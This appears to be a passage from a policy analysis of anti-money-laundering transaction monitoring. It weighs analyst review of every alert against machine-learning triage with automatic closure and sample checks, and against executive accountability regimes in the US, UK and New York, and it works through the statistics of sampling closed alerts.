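Supporters also value the analyst's written record. The senior analyst's note might read: "Cash from father's estate. Notary's inventory lists €47,500. Branch confirms limit on deposit machine." An auditor can ask for the inventory and call the branch. If the record shows only that cash deposits made up 80% of the score, an auditor can check the calculation but cannot learn where the money came from. The Dutch Banking Association describes the same difference between human narratives and model explanations, and concludes that banks using models should focus more on showing that the whole system works.

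How much auditors gain depends on what analysts write. A note such as "Activity consistent with profile" gives an auditor nothing to check. Even a good note records only the reasons the analyst gave, which may not be what decided the case, for instance if the analyst mostly relied on the model's score.

US banks do not have to record their reasons when they decide against filing a suspicious activity report. If they choose to, a short statement is usually enough under FinCEN's 2025 guidance. In *From Guidance to Action* (2025), the vendor Verafin describes a discussion among banks that expected to save some work on these records but saw no need for wholesale change. A US bank that relies on written reasons as a check should therefore require them in its own policy.

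A documented human decision also gives a bank good protection from criticism by examiners. The FFIEC tells examiners not to criticise a bank for failing to file a report if it followed its established process, unless the failure is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. This protection may explain why banks value human review even where nobody has shown that it catches more launderers.

### What banks say they do

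The Dutch Banking Association says that analysts currently decide whether to report a customer, whether a rule or a model raised the alert. It also says that analysts always review alerts when a bank uses AI to detect suspicious activity. But it then describes models that close obvious false alerts automatically, with staff from the first and second lines making random checks. On this account, people at Dutch banks do not review every closed alert, though they still make every decision to report a customer.

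Evidence from Commerzbank is similar but less specific. Ifrim (2026) interviewed Osman Saçarçelik, who is responsible for the German bank's global anti-money-laundering standards. He considers it unrealistic for AI to decide risk-relevant matters from end to end, and wants experts to verify its output and remain accountable. Most of his examples concern generative AI for tasks such as regulatory research and policy drafting, so they provide little evidence about who closes a low-scoring alert. He also says that supervisors increasingly ask why a system raised an alert in one case and not in another, and where the human oversight is.

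Commerzbank's plans may make this position harder to maintain. Computer Weekly's *Commerzbank to cut 3,000 jobs as it ‘leverages AI even more’* reports that the bank will invest €600 million in AI over four years and use AI agents for whole processes, including customer checks. The article does not give the number of compliance jobs among the 3,000.

*Managing team size to include AI Coworkers*, a blog post by Moody's, which sells compliance software, also leaves it to designated compliance staff to decide whether activity is suspicious and whether to report it. It warns that examiners may compare what a bank says about its use of AI with what it actually does. A bank that says an analyst decides every alert would fail that comparison if a triage model closed half of them.

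### Customers who never produced an alert

In the bank with 10,000 customers, the system's 400 alerts included 40 of the 50 customers who deserved investigation, so recall cannot exceed 80% even if analysts review every alert perfectly. If they wrongly close four of the 40 cases, recall falls to 72%.

Quality checks catch only some of the analysts' mistakes. If experienced colleagues re-read a random tenth of the 364 alerts that the analysts closed, they would have about a one-in-three chance of picking even one of the four wrong closures.

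Defenders of human review can accept all this and support below-the-line sampling to find missed customers, since they do not claim that reading alerts finds them. But the same analysts have to review both the alerts and the samples. The Dutch Banking Association reports that analysts' time is often scarce, so samples tend to be small and the results uncertain. It adds that analysts often simplify their reviews of sampled cases, for example by not contacting the customer. Analysts working this way could not tell the instructor with €35,000 unexplained from the instructor with a full inventory.

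### How many alerts are false, and what they cost

Most published figures on false alerts come from companies that sell software to reduce them. Sanction Scanner's *AI Powered Transaction Monitoring* cites McKinsey for a rate above 90% at most banks and Everest Group's 2025 benchmarking for 85–90%, with 30 to 45 minutes of first review per alert. Facctum's *AML False Positive Report*, also from a vendor, gives 85–95% false alerts and 20 to 60 minutes each, with 1–5% of alerts leading to a report. It calls the first range "verified" but supports it only by saying that industry studies and regulatory discussions widely cite it.

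By contrast, only about a quarter of banks in *The State of AML Compliance in 2026*, a survey by the market-research firm Liminal, put their false-alert rate above 40%. The surveyed banks may be counting differently, for instance by treating any alert that deserved a closer look as a true one. The survey also found slower reviews than the vendors claim, with 53% of respondents spending an hour or more on each alert and a quarter spending four hours or more. The share of false alerts is uncertain, but none of these sources suggests that reviewing one takes little time.

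Sanction Scanner calculates that a bank with 1,000 alerts a day would spend 450 to 712.5 hours a day on false ones. The upper figure assumes that 95% of alerts are false, but the benchmark Sanction Scanner cites has a maximum of 90%. The benchmark's own numbers give a range of 425 to 675 hours, which would take roughly 53 to 84 analysts working eight hours each.

Banks and the US government also disagree about how long a report takes. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, surveyed 15 members with at least $100 billion in assets. Its *BPI Survey Finds FinCEN Significantly Underestimates SAR Filing Demands* (2024) gives a figure of 21.41 hours per report filed, compared with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98 hours. Part of the gap may come from what each side counts. The ABA Banking Journal (2020) reported that FinCEN had previously counted only the work of filling in the form,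 and then proposed to add case reviews and documentation. The expanded estimate may still leave out alerts that analysts close before they become cases.

The banks' figure is at least plausible if it includes those alerts. If 1–5% of alerts lead to a report, as Facctum claims, the bank reads 20 to 100 alerts for each report. At half an hour each, that takes 10 to 50 hours.

US banks, savings associations and credit unions filed more than 2.193 million suspicious activity reports in 2025, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). Those reports would take about 4.3 million hours at FinCEN's rate and 47 million at the banks' rate, though smaller banks may need less time per report than the 15 banks surveyed.

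Long queues can also make analysts review alerts less carefully. EY's *Rethinking transaction monitoring for AML* describes investigators who clear queues instead of analysing complex activity, and managers who measure success by how fast they close alerts. The consultancy sells advice on changing such systems, but the incentive it describes is plausible, since an analyst who has to close twelve alerts a day has reason not to wait a week for a document such as a notary's inventory.

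Defenders reply that nobody knows an alert is false until someone has examined it. This is true of each alert, but a bank with years of past decisions can estimate the risk for a group of similar ones, and that estimate may be good enough. A better reply is that banks could reduce false alerts by addressing their causes. When Liminal asked about the biggest challenge in transaction monitoring, 27% of respondents named integration with existing bank systems and 16% named false alerts. If Liminal is right that fragmented data causes much of the problem, banks could connect their data and raise fewer alerts, while a person still reads each one.

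Banks could also spend less time on easy cases. In the example, 360 of the 400 alerts were false, and reviewing them at 45 minutes each takes 270 hours a month. Five-minute reviews would cut that to 30 hours, which even a small team could manage. But five minutes is too short to contact a customer or check with a branch, which is how the senior analyst learned where the instructor's money came from.

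## The case for automatic closure with sample checks

If an analyst can spare only five minutes for an easy alert, the bank may do better to let a model close it and give the analyst more time for a harder one. Supporters of this approach argue that analysts' attention is limited. Reading an alert that is almost certainly false rarely changes anything, and it takes time the analyst could use to ask the driving instructor about her unexplained €35,000. Staff would still check samples of the closed alerts to find out what the model gets wrong.

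This argument depends on how many suspicious cases the model closes and how many more the analysts catch with the time it saves them. A bank cannot observe either number directly.

### Closing alerts and ranking them

To build a triage model, developers label past rule-generated alerts with the outcomes analysts recorded, then train a supervised model to estimate the probability that a new alert will lead to a report. The Dutch Banking Association recommends including features that lower the score, such as stable past behaviour, as well as features that raise it. This makes sense because the model is mainly used to recognise innocent customers.

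The bank then sets an alert threshold. If the café's festival deposit scores 0.002 and the threshold is 0.01, the alert closes without an analyst opening it, which is called suppression. In ranking, or prioritisation, the same score only affects the alert's place in the queue. A bank can also combine the two by closing the lowest-scoring alerts and ranking the rest.

A suspicious alert that ranks too low is reviewed late, whereas one that falls below the closure threshold is never reviewed, but this difference exists only if the bank can finish its queue. If it can't, it in effect closes the lowest-ranked alerts without anyone having to approve how many suspicious ones it misses.

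*Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (Gerlings and Constantiou, 2022) draws on 23 interviews carried out in 2020 and 2021 at a European bank that tested two ways of using a model's alert scores. The bank ran its payments through 70 to 100 rules, and the model scored the alerts from some of the simpler ones. In one test, the bank closed the lowest-scoring alerts automatically, which reduced the investigators' workload by about 20%. In the other, it closed no alerts automatically but showed the scores to investigators and to the coordinators who assign the work.

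Coordinators liked the ranking because they could deal with the most suspicious alerts first. However, one investigator said that seeing a high priority influenced how they treated an alert, and another worried about bias towards the model's score. In the closure test, investigators did not see the model, so it could not influence them. But the model produced only a score, without the written explanation that investigators gave when they closed an alert.

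### A test on half a million alerted transfers

Eddin, Bono and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs*, tested suppression on past alerts from an unnamed bank. Five of the seven authors worked at Feedzai, a company that sells detection software. The data covered about half a million alerted transfers between 400,000 accounts over roughly a year. Fewer than 3% of the alerted accounts were suspicious, meaning they were involved in a transfer the bank had reported.

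They trained their models on the oldest 60% of the data, compared 50 of them on the next 10%, and tested on the most recent 30%. This order matters because a bank always applies a triage model to alerts newer than its training data. They aimed to remove 80% of the false alerts and measured how many suspicious accounts stayed in the queue.

The best model that used only each account's own payments kept close to 80% of them. Eddin and colleagues then drew a graph of the payments, with accounts as points and transfers as lines between them, and tried two kinds of feature based on it:

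- **Counterparties.** They counted how many other accounts each account dealt with, and how many those accounts dealt with in turn. This raised recall by 11.6 percentage points.
- **Links to known suspects.** A method called GuiltyWalker follows 50 random chains of transfers from an account and records how often, and how soon, they reach an account already known to be suspicious. This raised recall by 13.4 points, or 15.5 when combined with the counterparty features.

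GuiltyWalker would probably perform worse in a working bank. It assumes that the bank knows the outcome of yesterday's alerts, but investigations take much longer than a day. With a seven-day delay, the gain fell to 6.4 points, and the method no longer improved on the counterparty features alone. The labels may also have inflated its results. Eddin and colleagues marked both accounts in a reported transfer as suspicious, so suspicious accounts came in connected pairs, which is the pattern GuiltyWalker is designed to detect.

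Overall, they report removing 80% of false alerts while keeping over 90% of the suspicious accounts. If 30 of 1,000 alerted accounts were suspicious, then at 90% recall analysts would read about 221 alerts instead of 1,000 and find 27 of the suspicious accounts. Precision would rise from 3% to 12%, but the bank would miss three suspicious accounts and fall short of the 95% recall that the Dutch Banking Association gives as an example target. A bank could get closer to that target by closing fewer alerts.

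This test used past data and counted a closure as correct whenever the bank had not reported the account. If an analyst had wrongly closed an alert, the test also counted the model's closure of that alert as correct.

The European bank saved 20%, far less than the 80% in this test. The figures are not directly comparable, because the bank used its model only on selected rules and had to stay within its own tolerance for misses. Still, the 20% is probably a better guide to what a cautious bank saves when it first introduces automatic closure.

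### Results from live systems

More recent results from working banks are encouraging, but most of them are for systems that do something other than close alerts.

In June 2026 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the territory's banks, published *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime*, which reports that a global bank reduced false positives by 60%, detected two to four times as much suspicious activity and sped up its investigations by about 50%. The HKMA does not say how the bank measured these results or over what period. The bank also moved from relying on fixed rules to using a model that looks for suspicious behaviour itself, so we can learn little from these results about closing alerts that rules have raised.

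A regional bank described in the same publication uses one model to rank alerts from its existing system and a second to score customers on their wider behaviour. The HKMA considers dealing with alerts first especially important for smaller banks, which need to control their alert volumes before trying anything more advanced.

HKMA (2024) reported that banks using AI had increased the share of alerts that end in a report without making their systems less effective. The higher share alone would not be good evidence for automatic closure, because it rises whenever a bank closes mostly false alerts, even if the bank also closes some serious ones.

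Some banks see ranking alerts as a step towards closing them automatically. *GRC Corner* (2025), in Banking Today, a magazine for Hong Kong bankers, describes a bank that began by ranking its alerts, with the long-term goal of clearing the low-risk ones without manual work.

A better model can also create more work. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a month-long live trial, with three analysts, of a system for finding money mules. Monthly alerts rose from 211 under the old rules to 302, which the paper attributes to broader coverage. The analysts also suggested that when an account shows suspicious signs but has moved little money, the bank could watch it for a few weeks instead of closing the alert or investigating it, because such accounts often do something worse in that time. A triage model could use the same option for alerts just under the threshold.

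The published evidence for closure itself is limited. The European bank showed that closure saves work, and Eddin and colleagues showed that a model can separate most false alerts from suspicious ones in past data. Neither result shows how many launderers a bank misses once it stops reading the low-scoring alerts. The bank has to estimate that number by checking samples of the alerts it closes.

### What a clean sample proves

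Suppose a bank's rules raise 10,000 alerts a month, of which 500 deserve a report. A triage model closes 6,000 alerts, including 15 of the 500. Analysts read the remaining 4,000, including the other 485 that deserve a report. Precision rises from 5% to about 12%, and recall is 97%, though this recall covers only customers whom the rules flagged. At 45 minutes per alert, the bank saves 4,500 hours a month.

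The bank does not know about the 15, so it takes a random sample of the closed alerts. If it has closed *N* alerts, *m* of them wrongly, then a sample of *n* alerts will contain none of the wrong ones with a probability of about

$$P(\text{none}) \approx \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^m$$

If the model closed 15 cases that deserved a report, the chance that reviewers would find none of them in a sample of 300 would be $0.95^{15}$, or about 46%.

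By the same formula, if the model had wrongly closed 58 alerts, a sample of 300 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time. At 95% confidence, an error-free sample is therefore compatible with up to about 58 misses. With 58 misses and the same 485 cases in the analysts' queue, recall would be 89%. A manager who hears only that the sample contained no errors cannot tell whether the model catches 97% of the deserving cases or 89%.

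Larger samples give more assurance. The third column of the table shows the largest number of misses that would still be plausible, at 95% confidence, if the sample contained none.

| Closed alerts sampled | Chance of finding none of the 15 | Misses still plausible after a clean sample | Time at 45 minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 46% | 58 | 225 hours |
| 600 | 21% | 28 | 450 hours |
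| 1,090 | 5% | 15 | 818 hours |
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 7 | 1,500 hours |

The bank has to sample about 1,090 closed alerts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 15. Checking them would take less than a fifth of the time that closure saves, so a bank that has time to investigate its alerts properly also has time to check a decent sample.

The bank can also combine samples from several months. If it samples 300 alerts a month and the model keeps closing 15 deserving cases a month, the chance of four clean samples in a row is only about 5%. Over a year, the reviewers should find about nine missed cases. This works only if the model, the threshold and customers' behaviour stay much the same, because clean samples from an old version of the model are weak evidence about a new one.

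### Which alerts to sample

Below-the-line sampling can be random or targeted. A random sample represents all 6,000 closed alerts, so the bank can use it to estimate how many cases it missed in total. Each missed case found in a sample of 300 represents 20 among the closed alerts. The estimate is crude because it moves in steps of 20, but it is right on average.

A targeted sample focuses on alerts just under the threshold. Suppose ten of the 15 missed cases are among the 1,000 closed alerts with the highest scores. A random sample of 300 from this group would include at least one of them about 97% of the time, and three on average. Targeted sampling is therefore a much better way to check whether the threshold is slightly too high.

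However, the bank must not scale up a targeted sample as if it were random. Scaling up three missed cases among 300 alerts would give an estimate of 60 among the 6,000, when there are really 15. A targeted sample also leaves out the other 5,000 closed alerts, where the model might be confidently wrong. For instance, a model with no feature for trade payments may give a very low score to an alert about a fake invoice. Moving the threshold a little would not catch that case, so the bank needs some random sampling as well.

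In above-the-line sampling, analysts investigate some of the cases that scored over the threshold. The Dutch Banking Association recommends this for models that target new risks, because the bank has no reliable past outcomes to test them on. For example, before the bank starts using a new model, analysts could investigate 50 of the customers it would flag. This gives an estimate of the model's precision but not of what it misses. Once a triage model is running, analysts read everything over the threshold, so the bank can estimate precision without a separate sample.

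Analysts usually investigate the sampled cases, whichever method the bank uses. The Dutch Banking Association describes random checks of closed alerts in which staff from both the first and second lines take part. At the European bank, dedicated investigators and the staff responsible for the risk checked the alerts the model had closed. Gerlings and Constantiou found that automatic closure moved responsibility for closed alerts from the investigators to the developers. This is a good reason for someone outside the development team to draw the sample, since developers have an interest in finding few errors.

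These reviews also give the bank its only new labels for alerts that the model closes. Without them, developers could retrain the model only on cases that earlier versions had passed to analysts.

### Why quick reviews give different labels

The arithmetic so far holds only if reviewers recognise a wrongly closed alert when they read it. But reviewers often take shortcuts with sampled cases, and the Dutch Banking Association warns that this changes what their labels mean. After a quick review, "no report" may mean only that nothing in the file looked wrong, whereas after a full investigation it means that someone looked for an explanation and found one.

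If reviewers recognise two out of three missed cases in a quick review, the chance of finding none of the 15 in a sample of 300 rises from 46% to about 60%, and a clean sample is compatible with as many as about 88 misses instead of 58.

Quick reviews can also mistake correct closures for missed cases. A reviewer who never contacts the driving instructor might count her as a missed case, although the notary's inventory would have explained her deposits. If developers retrain the model on that label, it will learn to keep similar alerts open.

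A bank can deal with this at moderate cost. Reviewers could read the whole sample quickly, then fully investigate every doubtful alert and a random tenth of those that looked fine. That tenth would show how often the quick reviews miss something, although with so few cases a reliable figure would take many months.

### Who sets the number of misses

A bank that closes alerts automatically has to decide how many suspicious cases it is willing to miss. The Dutch Banking Association says the bank must set this tolerance clearly, and the Wolfsberg Group says people must explain and agree on it. The Wolfsberg Group also expects senior management to accept any change in what the bank reports, and wants banks to be ready to explain it to supervisors. The HKMA calls for a board-approved statement of AI risk appetite.

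At the European bank, the model validation team set the tolerance together with the model's owner and a risk committee, and then validated the model. This is questionable because validators who helped choose the number of acceptable misses may find it awkward to say later that it was too high. It would be better for senior management to set the tolerance on the compliance officer's advice, and for validators to test whether the model stays within it.

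Management should see the tolerance as a number of cases as well as a percentage. In the example, a target of 95% recall allows the model to close 25 deserving cases a month, or 300 a year. The bank should also set separate limits for different risks, since missing 25 cases of human trafficking is worse than missing 25 cases of minor tax evasion. It can exclude some alerts from automatic closure, as the European bank did with its more complex rules.

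Staffing should not determine the tolerance for misses. If management first decides how many analysts it wants and then raises the threshold until they can handle the alerts, it accepts however many misses result. US authorities penalised U.S. Bank in 2018 for limiting its alerts to suit its staffing.

### When to reopen closed alerts

The Dutch Banking Association recommends retraining or withdrawing a model whose performance has drifted, but it does not say what should happen to the alerts the model has already closed. Retraining only helps with future alerts, so launderers the model missed remain customers.

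One approach is to reopen alerts when a sample contains more misses than the bank's tolerance implies. If the bank tolerates 15 misses among 6,000 closed alerts, a random sample of 300 from a model at that limit would contain three or more misses only about 4% of the time. Three misses in one month's sample would therefore be good evidence that the model is exceeding the tolerance, and the bank should reopen alerts, starting with those closest to the threshold.

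This trigger is not sensitive enough to use alone. If the model were wrongly closing 60 alerts a month, four times the tolerance, a sample of 300 would contain three or more of them only about 58% of the time. So the bank should also act on what it finds, even if it finds only one case:

- If a missed case involves a serious crime, analysts should search the closed alerts for others with the same pattern.
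- If a data feed was broken, for example because cash deposits were missing for a week, the bank should rescore every alert from that week.
- If a customer whose alert the model closed comes up again, in a new alert or a police inquiry, the investigator should reopen the old one.

Investigators at the European bank already had to do the last of these, because they sometimes combined several alerts into one case and found that the model had closed some of them. One investigator called this repeated work the main risk of automatic closure.

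The bank can decide which alerts to reopen without having staff read all 6,000. When developers retrain the model, they can run the new version on the closed alerts and send those that now score above the threshold for review. This takes little work as long as the bank has kept the data behind each alert.

### Matching alerts to reviewers

A single threshold treats every alert with the same score as equally worth reading, whoever reads it. Methods called learning to defer take into account how well the available reviewers would handle each case. In a simple version, the system assigns alerts so as to maximise

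$$\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\, p_i\,(1 - e_{ij})$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that alert *i* deserves a report, and $e_{ij}$ is the probability that reviewer *j* would wrongly close an alert *i* that deserves one. The variable $a_{ij}$ is 1 if reviewer *j* gets alert *i* and 0 otherwise. Each alert goes to at most one reviewer, no reviewer gets more alerts than they have time for, and the bank closes any unassigned alerts.

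Suppose an analyst has time to read one more alert. A trade payment has a 4% chance of deserving a report, but the analyst misses half of suspicious trade cases. A series of cash deposits has a 3% chance, and the analyst misses only a tenth of suspicious cash cases. Reading the trade alert would catch $0.04 \times 0.5 = 0.02$ cases on average, while reading the cash alert would catch $0.03 \times 0.9 = 0.027$. The analyst should read the cash alert, although a ranking by score would put the trade alert first. If a trade specialist has time and misses only a tenth of suspicious trade cases, the trade alert should go to the specialist, who would catch $0.04 \times 0.9 = 0.036$ cases on average.

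Banks already do some of this by hand. Coordinators at the European bank assigned alerts by type and urgency to teams that specialised in certain rules or in local regulation. Software could do the same for thousands of alerts at once and adjust when a specialist is on holiday.

The difficulty is estimating $e_{ij}$. Researchers have tested learning to defer on fraud data, where outcomes are easier to find out. Cardholders complain about payments they did not make, so the bank soon finds out whether its analyst was right. With laundering, the customer has no reason to complain, and banks rarely find out what came of their reports. Gerlings and Constantiou note that research on transaction monitoring tends to use card fraud data because laundering data is so sensitive. A good result on fraud data therefore doesn't show that a bank could measure its analysts' mistakes on laundering well enough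 to use the method.

The method can also hide a weakness in the team. In the example, if the bank has no trade specialist, the system will keep closing trade alerts because the analysts are bad at reviewing them. The bank should train someone to review these alerts, but it will only notice the need if somebody checks which kinds of alerts never reach a reviewer.

A simpler method, which needs no data about individual analysts, is to have people review the alerts on which the model is unsure, even those with low scores. The Dutch Banking Association mentions statistical techniques that measure a model's confidence in each prediction and can reveal blind spots. It sees them mainly as tools for development and validation, because they are not always practical for the number of cases in a live system.

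### Leaving suspicious cases unread on purpose

Many people object to automatic closure because the bank knows that some of the alerts it closes are suspicious. In the example, management uses the model despite expecting it to close about 15 cases a month that deserve investigation.

The usual reply is that every monitoring system leaves some suspicious activity unreviewed. A bank with a rule for cash deposits above €10,000 knows that some launderers deposit €9,000, and it doesn't review those deposits either. One large bank in the HKMA's publication discovered what its rules had overlooked when its new model gave a high risk rating to a group of customers the rules had rated as medium risk. The bank escalated 70% of them for investigation and ended its relationship with many of them over financial crime concerns.

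This reply is right that every bank has to choose what to leave unread. A triage model makes that choice easier to examine, because the bank can estimate how many suspicious alerts were closed and has a list of the closed alerts to check. Few banks could produce a similar list of everyone who stayed just under a cash limit.

But closing an alert is different from never raising one, because the bank's own rules flagged the customer and the bank then chose not to review the alert. If that customer turns out to be a trafficker, the closed alert will be on file with its score, and a policy of tolerating 15 such misses a month will be hard to defend in public. The reply also shows only that some misses are unavoidable, which doesn't justify adding 15 to those the rules already cause unless the bank gets something in return.

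Automatic closure should give the bank better investigations. Suppose that analysts who read all 10,000 alerts are so rushed that they wrongly close 10% of the 500 deserving cases, or 50 a month. If a triage model wrongly closes 15 of those cases first, analysts see the other 485. The bank then misses fewer cases overall if analysts wrongly close less than about 7% of the 485, since 7% is about 34 cases, which brings the total missed to 49.

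Cutting the analysts' error rate from 10% to under 7% seems achievable if the bank keeps its staff. Even after reviewing a sample of 1,090 closed alerts, analysts could spend about 100 minutes on each remaining alert instead of 45, which leaves time to call a branch or ask a customer for a document. But if the bank cuts the team so that everyone works at the old pace, analysts will still wrongly close 10% of what they see, and the bank will miss about 64 deserving cases a month instead of 50.

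None of the studies or supervisors' accounts measured whether analysts made fewer mistakes after a model took over the easy alerts. Two remarks from the European bank suggest that a bank may be tempted to use the time saved to reduce staff rather than mistakes. One investigator valued the model partly because it reduced the risk of having too many people, who would be idle for much of the month. A data scientist said that the investigators' department was mainly concerned with staff numbers.

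## The case for accountability over case-by-case review

A senior manager, not the analysts, decides whether the hours a triage model saves go into better investigations or a smaller team. Supporters of accountability want that manager to answer for the result. They consider human approval of each decision a weak safeguard, and think a bank is safer if a named executive has to keep the whole system within stated limits, show by testing that it stays there, and face consequences if it does not.

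Some regulators leaned toward accountability in 2026. In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation between countries, saw overall accountability as more important than a human in the loop. The report concerned generative AI, not money laundering. In a June speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed AI agents, meaning software that acts on its own. According to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*, she doubted that firms could realistically keep a person in the loop for every action an agent takes, and said that "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed".

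*BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that firms made the same complaint to the Bank of England in February. However, the firms would also save money by employing fewer reviewers.

These doubts apply only partly to transaction monitoring. Computer Weekly reported that Breeden's examples were shopping and trading by AI agents. A trading agent can place thousands of orders before anyone has read the first, whereas an alert about a café's cash deposit can wait until morning. Speed is therefore no reason to take people out of alert review, but volume might be if a bank has so many alerts that its analysts only glance at each one.

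### Why a signature on every case can mislead

Ben Green made the general argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in public bodies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that staff be able to overrule the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them rely on people noticing when the algorithm is wrong, but Green concluded from earlier research that people often cannot. They follow bad advice, and when they overrule the algorithm, they frequently make the decision worse.

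He then argued that such policies can do harm. An agency can more easily adopt a flawed algorithm if it can point to a human reviewer as the safeguard. If something goes wrong, the reviewer takes the blame, although other people chose and built the algorithm.

Suppose the triage model from the earlier example gives low scores to 6,000 alerts a month, 15 of which deserve a report. The bank does not allow automatic closure, so analysts spend five minutes confirming each closure, or 500 hours in total. An examiner would see 6,000 human decisions. But the same 500 hours would be enough for about 667 full investigations of 45 minutes each. If ten of the 15 cases are among the 1,000 alerts nearest the threshold, and the bank investigates 667 of those alerts at random, analysts would come across six or seven of the cases. To do as well, analysts confirming closures would have to spot almost half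 of the 15 cases while spending only five minutes on each alert and calling no one.

Green wants agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed human oversight works, and then to let the public review this evidence before they adopt the algorithm. A bank could produce the evidence by testing its analysts on cases with known answers. Public review is harder, because publishing the model's features and thresholds would help launderers avoid detection. A supervisor would have to review the evidence on the public's behalf.

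Green studied decisions made by governments, not banks, and did not test whether a named executive would do better than a reviewer. His argument gives banks a reason to distrust untested human review, but an executive who signs off on a model without understanding it is not a better safeguard.

### What the accountable executive does

Suppose the bank makes its head of financial crime answerable for transaction monitoring. She and the board agree in writing that the triage model may close at most 25 cases a month that deserve investigation, and that it may not close any alert linked to human trafficking. She cannot promise that the bank will catch everyone. In City AM's *Bank of England*, Jem Davis, the Bank of England's chief compliance officer, similarly thinks that firms probably cannot eliminate bias but can manage it, partly by testing models and monitoring outcomes.

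Each month the executive receives the results of the random sample of closed alerts and the age of the oldest unread alert. She can also ask for planted cases. Testers invent accounts that follow known laundering patterns and run them through a copy of the system, so they know in advance which ones it ought to catch. If it catches 180 out of 200, its detection rate is 90%, with a margin of error of

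$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{200}} \approx 0.04$$

The true detection rate for cases like these is then probably between 86% and 94%, so a system that is supposed to catch 95% has failed. A good result would be weaker evidence than a bad one, because testers can only plant schemes they have thought of, and an invented launderer may be easier to spot than a real one.

The executive and the board should also agree beforehand what happens after a failed test. For example, the executive might have to suspend automatic closure of the affected type of alert within two days. Without such a rule, the people who run the model can spend weeks arguing that the sample was unlucky. If the executive ignores the rule, the board can cut her bonus or dismiss her, and a regulator may be able to take action against her personally.

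### Switching the model off

The power to switch a model off is easier to write into a policy than to use. Firms that trade by algorithm in the EU and the UK must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, and a firm that does so stops trading and takes on no new positions. A bank that switches off its monitoring still processes payments and still has a legal duty to monitor them, so it needs another way to monitor them.

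For a triage model, the obvious fallback is to send every alert to an analyst. That would add 6,000 alerts a month, or 4,500 hours of work, enough for about 28 full-time analysts. If the bank cut its team after introducing the model, the executive can't switch the model off without creating a large backlog. She could still return to an earlier version, or stop the model from closing one type of alert.

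An alert-generating model needs a different fallback, usually the old rules. These will help only if the bank has kept their data feeds running and somebody still knows how to operate them. A bank that relies on the old rules should rehearse switching to them, perhaps once a year.

It also makes sense to let the compliance officer stop automatic closure without anyone else's approval, but to require the executive and the validators to agree before it restarts. Running a bad model for a week leaves suspicious customers unexamined, which is worse than paying overtime because a good model was stopped for a week.

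### Annual certification in New York

New York's Department of Financial Services requires a firm's board or a senior officer to certify by 15 April each year that the firm's monitoring programme complied with its rule, Part 504, in the previous year. Part 504 took effect in 2017 and applies to banks that the state charters or licenses, and to some other firms such as money transmitters. The signatories confirm that they have reviewed the necessary reports and opinions and taken all steps needed to check compliance, and that the programme complies to the best of their knowledge.

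The rule requires a bank to match its detection scenarios and thresholds to its risk assessment, and to test the system before and after launch, including its data, logic and any models. The bank must also provide funding and qualified staff for the programme. If the bank finds an area that needs material improvement, it must document the problem and its plan to fix it.

The Part 504 certificate is probably most useful before anyone signs it, because a senior officer who has to sign in April has a reason to ask in February whether all the payment data reaches the model. But the rule sets no minimum recall (the share of launderers the system catches), so the officer certifies only that the bank has a suitable system and has tested it.

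The Department's tougher 2015 draft threatened officers with criminal penalties for false certificates and barred banks from using a shortage of staff to review alerts as a reason for changing a programme. The final rule contains neither provision, but a false certificate can still be costly. In 2022, Robinhood's cryptocurrency business received a $30 million penalty, partly for an improper certification.

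### Personal responsibility in the United Kingdom

The UK's senior managers regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, ties responsibility to a person rather than to a yearly document. Regulators approve each senior manager, who has a written statement of responsibilities. One of them must answer for the bank's defences against financial crime. The money laundering reporting officer, the UK's version of the compliance officer, also holds a senior manager role.

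To punish a manager under the regime's duty of responsibility, a regulator has to establish that:

- the bank broke a regulatory requirement;
- the manager was responsible for that part of the business at the time;
- the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach.

The regulator can then fine the manager or restrict what they may do, including when the failure involves technology. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, used the regime's conduct rules to fine TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over a failed computer migration.

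The duty covers everything the manager does during the year, so it is broader than a certificate. But it applies only if the bank has broken a requirement. If a triage model wrongly closes 15 alerts a month, and the bank carefully chose and properly tested that tolerance, there may be no breach and nobody to punish. Supporters would say this is right, since the manager is responsible for running a sound system, not for catching every launderer.

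Personal liability can also give managers an unwanted incentive to keep an analyst's signature on every closed alert, even if they doubt that the analysts catch anything. The signatures give a manager who expects to defend her "reasonable steps" easy evidence of care, while a sample that reveals missed cases may look worse in a later investigation than no sample at all. Regulators could reduce this incentive by treating a test that finds errors as evidence in the manager's favour, provided that she acted on it.

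Responsibility for one model may also be split. Since 2024, the PRA has expected a bank to name a senior manager responsible for model risk if it uses its own models to calculate capital. That manager, the head of financial crime and the money laundering reporting officer could then share responsibility for a triage model. If a broken data feed leads the model to close hundreds of suspicious alerts, each of the three can reasonably blame another. The bank should therefore write down which of them decides whether to stop the model.

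In July 2025 the UK Treasury and the regulators consulted on making the regime less burdensome while keeping individual accountability, for example by requiring advance approval for fewer appointments.

### FinCEN's proposal to judge programmes by effectiveness

In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule requiring "effective" anti-money laundering programmes in the United States. A bank would have to establish a programme with risk assessments, controls, independent testing, training and a named officer in the United States, and then maintain it by implementing it "in all material respects". FinCEN accepts that no bank can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction.

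Once a bank had properly established its programme, FinCEN and the banking regulators would take serious action under the programme rule only over a "significant or systemic" failure. If a triage model wrongly closed one alert about a trafficker, that would probably be an isolated error. FinCEN's examples of possible failures include monitoring systems that miss material volumes or types of transactions. A bank would also risk such action if it ignored warnings from testers, examiners or its own staff, or reports of a growing backlog.

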